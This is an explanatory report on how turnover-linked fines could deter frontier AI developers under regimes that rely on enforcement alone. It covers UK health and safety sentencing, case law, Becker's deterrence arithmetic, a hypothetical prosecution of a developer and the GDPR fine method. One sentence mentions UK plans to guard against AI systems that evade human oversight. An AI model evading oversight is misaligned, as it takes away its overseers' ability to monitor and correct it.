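# Turnover-linked fines as the deterrent in AI safety regimes that rely on enforcement alone

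## Why a regime without licences depends on its fines

A turnover-linked fine is one whose starting point or legal maximum depends on the offender's turnover, meaning its total annual sales revenue before costs. Such fines matter for AI safety because some regimes would let developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) release a model without approval, and punish them afterwards if they had taken too little care.

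Three sets of rules tie fines to turnover. Judges in England and Wales follow a 2016 guideline on health and safety offences, which sorts offenders by turnover to set a starting point for the fine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps the fine for a large company at a percentage of its worldwide turnover. The EU AI Act of 2024 has similar caps, including one for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

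### Acting first and answering later

Someone who wants to open a café in England registers with the local council, which cannot refuse, and starts serving. Inspectors visit later, and the council can prosecute if the kitchen is filthy. This is an enforcement-only regime, in which a company needs no approval before it acts, but the authorities penalise it afterwards if it breached its duty. A pub, by contrast, may not sell alcohol until the council has licensed the premises. This is a permissioning regime, in which a company may not act until a regulator has approved its licence, its safety case or, as with nuclear power stations, both. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

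An enforcement-only regime acts after a breach, which may be well before any harm. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing the public to a risk of legionella from its cooling towers, though the prosecution had not shown that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. An enforcement-only regime for AI could likewise punish a reckless release that happened to cause no harm.

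A licensing authority can withhold a licence without first catching the applicant doing anything wrong, and the applicant then loses sales every day until it satisfies the authority. In a regime without licences, inspectors may still have powers to stop dangerous work, but they must find it first. When a company decides in private whether to pay for a safeguard, the regulator gives it little reason to do so except the prospect of a penalty, which for a company is usually a fine.

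Several writers on frontier AI would prefer licensing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for an "affirmative safety" regime, in which developers must show that a model is safe instead of waiting for others to identify its failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that this is efficient because developers have more information about their models, and have it earlier, and some of what they know is hard to pass on even under a duty to share it. This is a good point, but it doesn't settle the choice between the two regimes, because a general duty backed by a heavy penalty also leaves the developer to work out which precautions are adequate.

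Prior approval has its own drawback, which is delay. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. Neither jurisdiction licenses frontier models, so the figures don't measure how much delay licensing would cause, though it would be unlikely to speed up releases.

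### A duty to do what is reasonably practicable

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is the best-known British example of a broad safety duty that mostly works without licences. Under section 2, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business may put at risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, explains that the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. HSE therefore already regulates AI under the Act where its use affects safety at work. This covers a warehouse with an AI-guided forklift, but falls short of a general duty on the company that trained the model.

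"Reasonably practicable" has a fairly settled meaning. East Devon District Council's *Health and safety overview* says that the employer balances the degree of risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the courts have held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

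Under section 40, the prosecution has to show that the risk existed. The accused must then prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This reverses the usual rule in criminal trials. If AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator, a prosecutor who had to prove which further test was feasible, and at what price, would often fail. Under a rule like section 40, the developer would have to disclose its records and show that no further test was reasonably practicable.

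The standard would be harder to apply to frontier AI than to a mine roof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that a conventional risk assessment multiplies the probability of a hazard by its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite and the calculation is useless. The paper's remedy is the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a developer to stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate. This may not help, because no finite effort is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a court would still need an agreed, finite way to describe the risk. The paper also proposes the principle as a method of assurance for developers, not as a legal duty.

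### Where the UK proposals stand

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains the closest parliamentary proposal, a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm. The committee presents the duty as one of five approaches that may be necessary together, and warns that each has limits if pursued in isolation. Its list of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements includes the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and the absence of safety evidence before release, both of which point towards permissioning.

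Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), had called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

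None of this is law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By October 2026 the government had introduced no legislation to do so, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it. The 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme of legislation, contained no AI bill, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but ministers would not support it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on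 superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The government has instead used a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore stronger protections through the bill, including against AI systems that evade human oversight. A week later ministers tabled an amendment. According to Smith's hostile account, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come within scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The government is to consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

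As of early December 2026, no UK law places a general duty on frontier developers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The government bill that comes nearest would give ministers powers over some developers and leave the detail for later. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to it on 24 November, and four days later *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026) still described it as going through Parliament.

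### When a breach pays

If Parliament enacted such a duty and relied on fines to enforce it, how large would the fines have to be? The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach", which treats an offender as someone who weighs gains and losses like anybody else.

Write *g* for the gain from the breach, which is whatever the company earns or saves by breaching its duty. Write *F* for the fine and *p* for the probability that the authorities impose it and the company pays. A company that breaches keeps *g* in any event and loses *F* with probability *p*, so on average it comes out ahead by *g* − *pF*. If it complies, it comes out at zero. A company that weighs only money, and is indifferent to risk, therefore complies when

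*p* × *F* > *g*

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Suppose a developer can save £2m by skipping a safeguard, and faces a 30% chance of having to pay a £5m fine. The expected fine is £1.5m, so the developer gains £500,000 on average from the breach. To make the breach unprofitable on average, the regulator would have to raise the probability above 40%, or the court would have to raise the fine above about £6.7m.

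The example also shows how a fine can look adequate in court and still fail to deter. *Health and safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2015), the Sentencing Council's response to the consultation on the UK guideline, states that "it should not be cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions". A judge who compares the £5m fine with the £2m saving will correctly conclude that this offender would have done better to comply. But the company made its choice earlier, when it had a 70% chance of paying nothing. Unless the fine is scaled up to allow for offenders who get away, a penalty of two and a half times the gain still leaves the breach profitable.

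Becker's condition also explains why relying on fines appeals to governments. In the formula, a larger fine can make up for a lower probability of paying it, so a 3% chance of paying £50m deters as much as a 30% chance of paying £5m. Inspectors cost money, whereas raising a fine tenfold costs the state almost nothing, so in theory a small inspectorate with enormous fines deters as well as a large one with modest fines, and costs less. One limit is that a company cannot pay more than it has.

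Even a large fine deters only if there is some probability, *p*, that a company that breaks the rules will be caught and fined. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The inspectorate that followed in 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Frontier AI is an easier case in that only a handful of companies develop it, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests their models, has more than a hundred technical experts. But the Institute is not a regulator. As the business committee points out, it depends on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. An enforcement-only regime would need powers that the Institute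 lacks before anyone could credibly call *p* substantial.

### Why turnover, and what it misses

If the law set a single fixed fine, any sum large enough to deter the largest companies would destroy small ones, because companies differ in size by factors of thousands. A £1m fine equals half a year's sales for a firm with a turnover of £2m and may well close it, while a company with a turnover of £10bn takes in that much in under an hour.

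British courts faced this problem before 2016. Under the earlier guidance, a wealthy defendant should already have paid more than a poor one. But when the Sentencing Council reviewed actual sentences, it concluded that fines on larger organisations in cases involving a death were not fulfilling the purposes of sentencing. It wanted fines with enough economic impact to make managers and shareholders recognise the need to comply.

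Fines should follow a company's means, which could be measured by turnover, profit or assets. The Council chose turnover because courts can easily find it in accounts or annual reports, and because companies have less scope to manipulate it than other accounting measures. Profit depends on many of a company's own choices, such as what it pays its directors and what it charges its subsidiaries. A developer that spent all its revenue on computing power would report no profit, so a profit-linked fine would be zero.

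Businesses objected to basing fines on turnover. Sentencing Council officials, in a paper for the Council's July 2015 meeting, described the use of turnover and the level of fines as the most contentious issues in the consultation. The Electrical Contractors' Association said a fine could wipe out the whole annual profit of a contractor that made around £100,000 on a turnover of £10m. The Confederation of British Industry objected that firms of different sizes would pay grossly different fines for similar incidents. It also doubted that higher fines would prevent many accidents, because it thought most firms were already doing all they could. The Commons Justice Committee accepted that turnover was "something of a blunt instrument" but thought the guideline gave judges enough room to correct for it. The Council agreed, since the court must check the first figure against the offender's overall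 means and can raise or lower it.

Those corrections answer the complaint about thin margins better than they answer a more basic objection, that turnover measures neither the harm done nor the gain made. Becker argued that fines should depend on the harm offenders cause, and he rejected fines in proportion to income. Two developers, one with sales of £50m and the other with sales of £20bn, might skip the same £2m safeguard on equally dangerous models. Both would save the same amount and create the same risk to the public, but a fine set at a fixed share of turnover would be 400 times larger for the second.

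For AI, fines that are too low are more worrying than fines that are too high. A young developer may have small sales but much to gain from releasing its model a few months before a rival. A fine based on sales alone would therefore be lowest for the developers most tempted to break the rules.

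## Working out a fine under the UK health and safety guideline

Under the UK guideline, the judge grades the breach first, takes turnover into account at step 2 of nine, and can raise or lower the fine in later steps. There is no maximum fine for breaching the duties in the 1974 Act, and courts must follow the guideline unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice.

### Grading the breach

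At step 1 the judge assigns one of the Sentencing Council's four levels of culpability, which measure how far the offender fell below the required standard. Culpability is low when the failings were minor and isolated, or when the company made a significant but inadequate effort. It is medium when the company had suitable systems but did not follow them closely enough. It is high when the company ignored its employees' concerns, left out standard industry measures or let a breach run for a long time. It is very high when the company deliberately broke the law or flagrantly disregarded it.

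The judge then grades the harm that the breach could have done, since the offence lies in creating a risk. The seriousness of that harm runs from level A, which includes death, down to level C, and its likelihood is high, medium or low. A high likelihood of level A harm puts the case in harm category 1, the worst of four. A medium likelihood puts it in category 2, and a low likelihood in category 3. If the breach risked only level B harm, each of these drops by one category. The judge must then consider moving the case up a category, or well up within its range, if the breach exposed a number of people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm.

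The Court of Appeal (2019) reviewed a case against Bupa Care Homes that shows how the grading works. The company had let legionella risks persist at one of its homes for years, and a resident died of Legionnaires' disease. The sentencing judge found that the company's admitted failings were not a significant cause of that death. The judge thought the likelihood of a death was low, which meant category 3, but moved the case up to category 2 because the breach had exposed so many residents and staff.

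This grading barely distinguishes between the largest risks. A one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance could both count as low. A breach is graded Level A, the top of the scale, whether it might have killed one person or ten thousand. The number of people at risk can move the case up a category, but at the higher levels of culpability this only roughly doubles the starting point, which is a small increase for a ten-thousandfold difference in deaths.

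### The turnover bands

At step 2 the judge finds the company's annual turnover, normally from its last three years of accounts, and picks one of four tables. Each table has a starting point and a range for every combination of culpability and harm. These are the figures for the worst combination, very high culpability and harm category 1:

| Size of organisation | Turnover | Starting point | Range | Starting point as a share of turnover |
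|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | up to £2m | £250,000 | £150,000 to £450,000 | 12.5% at £2m, more below |
| Small | £2m to £10m | £450,000 | £300,000 to £1.6m | 22.5% falling to 4.5% |
| Medium | £10m to £50m | £1.6m | £1m to £4m | 16% falling to 3.2% |
| Large | £50m and over | £4m | £2.6m to £10m | 8% at £50m, then falling |

So the guideline sets fines by turnover band rather than in proportion to turnover. When a company's turnover grows from £49m to £51m, its starting point in the worst cases jumps from £1.6m to £4m. If its turnover then grows a thousandfold, the table still gives £4m, which is 8% of a £50m turnover but 0.008% of a £50bn turnover.

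HSE raised a version of this problem in a consultation whose outcome is reported in the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines* (2025). HSE asked whether a judge could use a lower starting point for a small company with sales of, for example, £2.5m, and a higher one for a medium company with sales of £48m. The Council replied that the adjustments at steps 3 and 4 were sufficient and that another formal adjustment at step 2 would overcomplicate the guideline.

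Turnover also affects the fine less than the name "turnover-linked fine" suggests. In the table for large organisations, the starting point rises from £10,000 for low culpability and harm category 4 to £4m for the worst cases, a factor of 400. Moving from the micro table to the large one multiplies the worst-case starting point by only 16. This partly answers the objection that turnover measures neither harm nor culpability, because the judge has assessed both, at least roughly, before choosing a table.

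Still at step 2, the judge adjusts the starting point for aggravating and mitigating factors. Relevant recent convictions are likely to raise the fine substantially. Cutting costs at the expense of safety, concealing the offence, falsifying documents and obstructing justice also raise it. The fine is lower if the offender has a good safety record, had effective procedures, made voluntary repairs or reported the offence to the authorities, particularly where they might never have found out.

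### Stepping back

At step 3, the judge checks the figure against the offender's overall means and against the guideline's test that offending should not be cheaper than taking precautions. To meet that test, the judge should normally add to the fine any quantifiable economic benefit the company gained from the offence, including costs it avoided. If that figure is not readily available, the court may use information from regulators and others about the general cost of operating within the law. The instruction to add the economic benefit is the only part of the calculation that ties the fine directly to the gain from the breach, and it is probably the most important sentence in the guideline for deterrence.

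The judge also considers profit, and may set a lower fine if the company's margin is thin or a higher one if it is high. The judge must consider whether the fine would put the company out of business, though the Council regards that outcome as acceptable in some bad cases. A company that can't pay at once may pay in instalments over several years.

At step 4 the judge considers how the fine would affect people who did nothing wrong, and may reduce it if it would cost employees their jobs, harm customers or the local economy, or leave the company unable to compensate victims or improve its safety. Losses to shareholders and directors do not count. Charities and public bodies normally get a substantial reduction if they can show that the fine would significantly affect their services.

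The judge then reduces the fine for any help the offender gave to prosecutors (step 5) and for a guilty plea (step 6). A plea at the first opportunity reduces it by a third. Step 7 covers compensation and ancillary orders, which a court can make alongside the fine. For instance, section 42 of the 1974 Act lets the court order the company to put right what was wrong. The cost of obeying that order should not ordinarily reduce the fine, because the company should have done the work already. At step 8 a judge sentencing for several offences checks that the total is just, and at step 9 the judge gives reasons.

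### A worked example

Take a company with a turnover of £60m, high culpability and a breach in harm category 1. The table for large organisations gives a starting point of £2.4m, within a range of £1.5m to £6m. Assume the aggravating and mitigating factors cancel out. The company avoided £0.8m of safety costs, so at step 3 the judge adds that sum and reaches £3.2m. Nothing at step 4 or 5 changes the figure. The company pleaded guilty early, so the judge takes off a third and fines it about £2.1m, or 3.6% of its turnover.

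The order of the steps has an odd effect. The judge added £0.8m to strip the company of its gain, but the discount for the plea applies to the whole £3.2m, so only about £0.53m of the addition survives. Write *S* for the fine before the judge adds the gain, and *g* for the gain. After a full discount for a guilty plea, the fine is

*F* = ⅔ × (*S* + *g*)

which is larger than *g* only if *S* is more than half of *g*. In the example *S* is £2.4m and half the gain is £0.4m, so the company ends up well out of pocket. Had it saved £6m by the same breach, it would have paid £5.6m and kept £400,000. A judge who noticed could raise the figure at step 3, where the guideline's own test gives every reason to do so, but no formula in the guideline does this automatically.

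The nine steps also do not provide for raising the fine because other offenders escape. In Becker's terms, a company that would save £0.8m by offending and pay £2.1m if penalised comes out ahead on average if its chance of having to pay is below about 38%.

### Very large organisations

The guideline has no table for very large organisations, which are those whose turnover "very greatly exceeds" £50m. Until the end of May 2025, its only sentence about them stated that it "may be necessary to move outside the suggested range to achieve a proportionate sentence". Since 1 June 2025, it has stated that "courts should consider fines outside the range for large companies". It also now states that no precise turnover makes an organisation very large, and that a judge cannot reach the right fine by applying a mathematical formula to the figures for large organisations.

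The Environment Agency, which prosecutes water companies under a similar guideline, had asked for clearer guidance. It objected that the words "may be necessary" implied that judges should start with the ranges for large companies, which it thought could hardly ever suit a very large one. It pointed out that a £5m fine affects a company with a turnover of £200m considerably more than one with a turnover of £4bn, and said courts should therefore consider raising the fine for size alone. HSE proposed nearly the same wording.

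The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association, by contrast, wanted judges to start with the figures for a large company and adjust from there, and to base any increase on the listed aggravating factors "rather than the size of the organisation alone". It also thought courts often failed to use the flexibility they already had, and gave too little credit to very large companies with a real commitment to safety. Eversheds Sutherland, a law firm that has defended such companies, asked solicitors and barristers in the field about their experience and reported that judges differed considerably in how they decided whether a company was very large.

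The Council changed the opening sentence much as the regulators had asked, and added that the size of the fine must depend on the seriousness of the offence. The barrister Thomas (2025), writing about the same change to the food safety guideline, notes that "should consider" is closer to a command than "may be necessary". But the Court of Appeal had already held, in a 2021 case about the housing association Places for People, that the ranges for large organisations do not apply to very large ones. Thomas therefore expects judges' method to change little, though he thinks they will find it easier to justify much higher fines.

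The amendment does not give a number. In 2021 a district judge sentencing Tesco called for an extra table. Thames Water had made the same request in 2019 and lost. According to IEMA's *Thames Water appeal against £2m fine dismissed*, the appeal judges thought that very large organisations varied too much in size and nature for a table, and that the Council had made an informed choice to give only general guidance. The Criminal Bar Association makes a good argument on the same side, that a threshold of, say, £300m would only raise the question of what to do with companies far above it.

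In practice the boundary is somewhere around that figure. Green, Mallon and Patel's *Very large organisations and regulatory offending* (2024) reviewed the appeals and concluded that a company with a turnover below £300m is probably not "very large", while one above £400m may well be. But the Court of Appeal put Places for People, with an average turnover of £298m, "squarely" among the very large. University College London, with a turnover of over £1bn, was sentenced using the table for large organisations because it is a charity.

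### How much more the largest companies pay

Two appeals in 2017 show how judges set fines when they depart from the guideline's tables. In *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017), the Court of Appeal considered the death of a contractor whose working platform was knocked over by a moving conveyor. Whirlpool's culpability and the likelihood of harm were both low, which for a large organisation means a starting point of £35,000. The court raised this to about £250,000 because a man had died, then doubled it to £500,000 because Whirlpool's turnover was about £700m. It then took off £50,000 for the company's excellent record and a third for its guilty plea, which left a fine of £300,000. The trial judge had imposed £700,000. At step 3 the court made no allowance for a recent loss of £165m, because the loss came from two exceptional items and the business was fundamentally profitable.

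Tata Steel UK, which had a turnover of over £4bn, was fined after two employees were seriously injured in separate accidents with machinery. For the more serious offence, the judge started with the £1.1m that the table gives for high culpability and harm category 2, then moved up one harm category to £2.4m to reflect the company's size. He raised the figure again at step 3 because senior managers had paid too little attention to day-to-day safety. The Court of Appeal approved of how he had accounted for size but cut the total fine from £1.985m to £1.5m, according to the New Law Journal's *R (Health and Safety Executive) v Tata Steel UK Ltd* (2017). Mondaq's *Successful appeal against health and safety fine in the Court of Appeal* explains that the judge had wrongly rated the likelihood of harm as high for one of the offences.

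Tata Steel's turnover was about six times Whirlpool's, yet its size multiplied the starting point by 2.2, compared with 2 for Whirlpool. The Court of Appeal acknowledged in Whirlpool's case that a turnover of £4bn had led to a step of one harm category "rather than extravagant multiples". Green and Mallon (2021), in *Sentencing very large organisations*, inferred that a very large organisation is unlikely to pay less than double the figure for a large one. On this evidence, a company that reaches the very large category can expect its fine to double, and can then grow a great deal without paying much more.

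Older cases follow the same pattern. Before the present guideline existed, the Court of Appeal dealt with two companies together in *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014). Sellafield, which handles nuclear waste, had set up its radiation monitors wrongly, so a few bags of radioactive waste passed as ordinary rubbish and four went to a landfill site. Nobody was harmed. The judges upheld a fine of £700,000, which they calculated was little more than a week's profit. They rejected Sellafield's argument that a £1m fine would suit only a major disaster, and stated that "there is no ceiling" on the amount.

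Network Rail, which runs the railway lines, had failed to make a level crossing safe, and a ten-year-old boy was very seriously injured when a train struck a car there. The court upheld a fine of £500,000 and called it generous to the company. It was uneasy about fining a company that has no shareholders taking profits, since the money would in effect come from the railway. The judges thought the company should have cut its directors' bonuses very significantly.

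The table below lists final fines and turnover. Courts imposed the Thames Water fine under the guideline for environmental offences and the Tesco fine under the guideline for food offences. The Court of Appeal cut the Places for People fine by £200,000 to £400,000 because the association is equivalent to a charity, according to 2 Hare Court (2021), the chambers of the association's barrister.

| Company | Year | Turnover | Final fine | Fine as a share of turnover |
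|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Rail | 2014 | £6.2bn | £500,000 | 0.008% |
| Sellafield | 2014 | £1.6bn | £700,000 | 0.04% |
| Thames Water | 2015 | £1.9bn | £250,000 | 0.01% |
| ConocoPhillips | 2016 | £4.8bn to £8.2bn | £3m | 0.04% to 0.06% |
| Tata Steel | 2017 | £4.2bn to £4.5bn | £1.5m | 0.03% to 0.04% |
| Whirlpool | 2017 | £0.7bn | £300,000 | 0.04% |
| Places for People | 2021 | £0.3bn | £400,000 | 0.13% |
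| Tesco | 2021 | £50bn | £7.5m | 0.015% |
| Kier Infrastructure | 2023 | £0.43bn | £4.4m | 1% |

These shares are tiny, but most of the cases were not very serious. Few of the companies had broken the law deliberately, and most had pleaded guilty. Where judges took a more serious view, the fine bore little relation to the company's size. In 2022 the Court of Appeal considered a £6.5m fine on Malcolm Ltd, whose turnover of £185m was too low for it to count as a very large company. The fine was 3.5% of its turnover and more than four times what Tata Steel paid.

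Environmental cases show how much larger a fine can be. In Thames Water's 2015 appeal, the judges said that in the worst cases the right fine might be as much as 100% of a company's pre-tax profit for the year, even if this came to more than £100m (quoted in Colvin). They also thought it wrong to fine a company more for its high turnover if its culpability was low or nil, because there was then no need to send its managers a message (DLA Piper, 2015). Thames Water had to pay £20.4m in fines and costs in 2017 for a series of pollution offences, according to CMS Law-Now's *Environment 20 million fine and costs* (2017), and in 2021 a judge fined Southern Water £90m for dumping untreated sewage over several years. Health and safety judges could draw on these cases, since the principles are largely the same, but their own fines are usually in the low millions.

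### Whose turnover counts

A subsidiary that commits an offence may be much smaller than its parent company. Under the guideline, the judge normally considers only the finances of the company being sentenced. In exceptional cases the judge may also count money that a "linked organisation", such as a parent company, could provide, but only if someone proves that the money is available and that it is proper to count it.

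In *R v NPS London Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a court must choose the table by the offender's own turnover, not its parent's. NPS London, which managed the refurbishment of a school, had failed to notice that an asbestos survey was deficient. Its turnover was £5m to £6m, but the sentencing judge used the table for large organisations because its parent's turnover was around £125m. The appeal judges cut the fine from £370,000 to £50,000 because, under company law, a subsidiary is a separate person with its own assets. They allowed an exception where, for example, a group had deliberately used a subsidiary to do the work to avoid or reduce its liability.

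A parent company's money can still prevent a fine from being reduced at step 3. NPS London was insolvent and would ordinarily have had a strong case for a reduction, but the court refused one because the accounts showed that the group had promised to keep the company trading. Tata Steel UK was making losses but also got no reduction, because its directors had told their auditors and the public, through the accounts, that they expected support from the parent in India.

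In the Bupa case, the subsidiary that ran the care home had a turnover of £77m to £89m, and the judge reached a fine of £2.25m at step 2. At step 3 she doubled it to £4.5m, largely because the Bupa group turned over about £11bn a year. The Court of Appeal reversed the increase, which halved the fine from £3m to £1.5m after the discount for a guilty plea. The subsidiary was profitable and could pay its own fine, so the parent's wealth was irrelevant. The court said that a special factor might one day justify an increase, but declined to guess what it would be.

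### A frontier developer in court

Suppose Parliament has placed a duty like the one in section 3 on AI developers, and a developer with a turnover of £10bn has breached it. Its own safety staff warned that a new model might help people make biological weapons and asked for further tests. Managers released the model without those tests, which saved £20m. Nobody has misused the model so far. The guideline would not automatically cover a new offence, but Thomas notes that courts may apply its general framework to food offences outside its scope, and a judge would probably do the same here.

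The court's first real choice is the level of culpability. If the managers knew that the law required the tests, the breach was deliberate and culpability is very high. If they ignored their staff but honestly believed the existing tests were enough, it is probably high. The defence would argue that it is medium because the developer had a testing system and merely failed to follow it. The harm at risk is plainly level A, but its likelihood is very uncertain, and experts for each side would disagree about it. A low likelihood means harm category 3, which the court might raise to category 2 because of the number of people at risk. A medium likelihood means category 2, which the court could raise to category 1 for the same reason.

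Before any allowance for size, the starting point could be £300,000 (medium culpability, harm category 3), £1.1m (high, category 2) or £4m (very high, category 1). The judge in the Tata Steel case began from the same box of the table as the middle case. If the court followed his approach to size and moved up one harm category, the middle figure would rise to £2.4m. The 2025 wording would support a fine well above that, but it does not indicate how far above.

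If the prosecution can prove the £20m gain, the judge adds it and the fine reaches £22.4m. Otherwise the fine stays at £2.4m, and an early guilty plea reduces it to £1.6m. An expert could estimate what the skipped tests would have cost the developer. The value of beating a rival to the market is also an "economic benefit derived from the offence", and may be far larger, but a criminal court would be reluctant to add a sum based on a sales forecast.

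Even with the £20m included, the one-third discount for the guilty plea cuts the fine from £22.4m to £14.9m, so the developer would have saved £5.1m by breaking the law. To keep the fine above the saving, the judge would have to set it at more than £30m before the discount. The guideline permits this, and its own test seems to require it. But the fine would be several times the size of any in the table of past cases, and the judge would expect an appeal.

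The developer's lawyers would cite Tata Steel, because a fine at the same share of turnover would be about £3.5m. The prosecution would cite Kier, whose share of turnover would give about £100m, and the statement in Thames Water's case about taking a whole year's profit. The Court of Appeal has repeatedly warned judges against this kind of arithmetic, so neither figure would bind the judge. If the developer makes a loss, the Thames Water statement would not help the prosecution, which would have to rely on turnover and assets, and the defence would ask for a reduction at step 3. Tata Steel and NPS London suggest that the judge should refuse the reduction if a parent company has promised to fund the losses. It is less clear whether an outside investor that had made the same promise would count as a linked organisation.

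This calculation assumes that the defendant is the company with the £10bn turnover. If the duty fell only on a British subsidiary with sales of £40m, the judge would have to use the table for medium organisations, where high culpability and harm category 2 give a starting point of £450,000. The judge could refuse a reduction because of the parent's wealth but, after the Bupa case, could hardly use it to justify an increase. If Parliament wanted the fine to reflect the developer's size, it would have to place the duty on the company that trains the model or change the rule about whose turnover counts.

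## Working out a fine under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

The UK guideline gives judges a starting point and no maximum, whereas the GDPR and the EU AI Act each set a maximum fine that rises with turnover and let the regulator choose an amount up to that limit. The maximum is easy to calculate from a company's accounts, but the fine itself is much harder to predict.

### The GDPR's two ceilings

The GDPR has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Personal data is information about identifiable people. The regime relies largely on enforcement alone, and national data protection authorities impose the fines. The GDPR applies to frontier developers because they train models on text about real people and store their users' conversations.

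Article 83 of the GDPR sets two ceilings on fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The lower ceiling is €10m or 2%, and it applies to organisational failures, such as leaving data insecure or skipping the assessment that the GDPR requires before a risky new use of data. The upper ceiling is €20m or 4%, and it applies to using data without a lawful basis, denying people their rights, sending data abroad without proper safeguards or disobeying an authority's order. The organisational failures are the GDPR's closest parallels to a developer skipping a safety test, and their maximum fine is half that for the upper tier.

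In both tiers, the percentage overtakes the fixed sum at a turnover of €500m, since 2% of €500m is €10m and 4% is €20m. Below that level the ceiling is fixed and can far exceed what a company could pay. A business with sales of €5m faces an upper-tier ceiling of €20m, four times its annual sales. Above €500m the ceiling rises in proportion to turnover, unlike the fines in the UK health and safety tables. The UK kept almost the same data protection rules after leaving the EU, with fixed sums of £8.7m and £17.5m, so a percentage ceiling for AI developers would have a precedent in British law.

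### The Board's five steps

Within the ceilings in Article 83, national authorities generally set the amount at their own discretion, provided that each fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, as Elvinger Hoss' *Calculation of fines under the GDPR* (2022) explains. According to the National Law Review, their fines varied so widely that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which they coordinate, drew up a common method. The final version, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), keeps the five steps of the 2022 draft, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on the calculation of administrative fines*.

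At step 1, the authority decides how many breaches it is dealing with. If a company broke several rules through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the most serious breach. If the breaches are unrelated, the authority can fine each one separately, and the total may exceed 4% of turnover.

In step 2, the authority sets the starting amount. It identifies the tier and then rates the seriousness of the breach based on its nature, gravity and duration, whether it was intentional or negligent, and how sensitive the data were. The starting amount is 0 to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high.

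The authority may then reduce that amount for companies with turnover below €500m. Without a reduction, a corner shop and a company with turnover of €400m would start from the same figure, because the same fixed ceiling applies to both. The last column below shows the reduced starting amount for a breach of medium seriousness in the upper tier, where the amount before the reduction is €2m to €4m.

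| Turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains | Result for a medium breach, upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| up to €2m | 0.2% to 0.4% | €4,000 to €16,000 |
| €2m to €10m | 0.3% to 2% | €6,000 to €80,000 |
| €10m to €50m | 1.5% to 10% | €30,000 to €400,000 |
| €50m to €100m | 8% to 20% | €160,000 to €800,000 |
| €100m to €250m | 15% to 50% | €300,000 to €2m |
| €250m to €500m | 40% to 100% | €800,000 to €4m |
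| over €500m | 100% | 0.4% to 0.8% of turnover |

The ranges overlap, so a company that crosses a boundary does not face the sudden jump it would under the UK guideline. JD Supra (2022) described the draft as requiring every authority to use the same starting points and then tailor the fine to the case. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version made the turnover ranges more prescriptive, but that authorities still do not have to follow them.

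Companies with turnover above €500m get no reduction, because the ceiling already reflects their size. The fine for a breach of a given seriousness therefore starts at the same share of turnover whether a company has sales of €1bn or €100bn.

The weak point of step 2 is the width of the top band. For a company with a turnover of €100bn, the starting amount for a highly serious breach in the upper tier can be anywhere from €800m to €4bn. The Board advises authorities to choose a higher starting amount within the band for more serious breaches, but the official who writes the decision still has wide discretion.

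At step 3 the authority adjusts for other circumstances. Earlier breaches raise the fine, and prompt action to limit the harm can lower it. Article 83 also lists financial benefits gained and losses avoided, so the authority may increase the fine if it can show that the company profited from the breach. It does not have to add the whole gain, whereas a British judge normally should.

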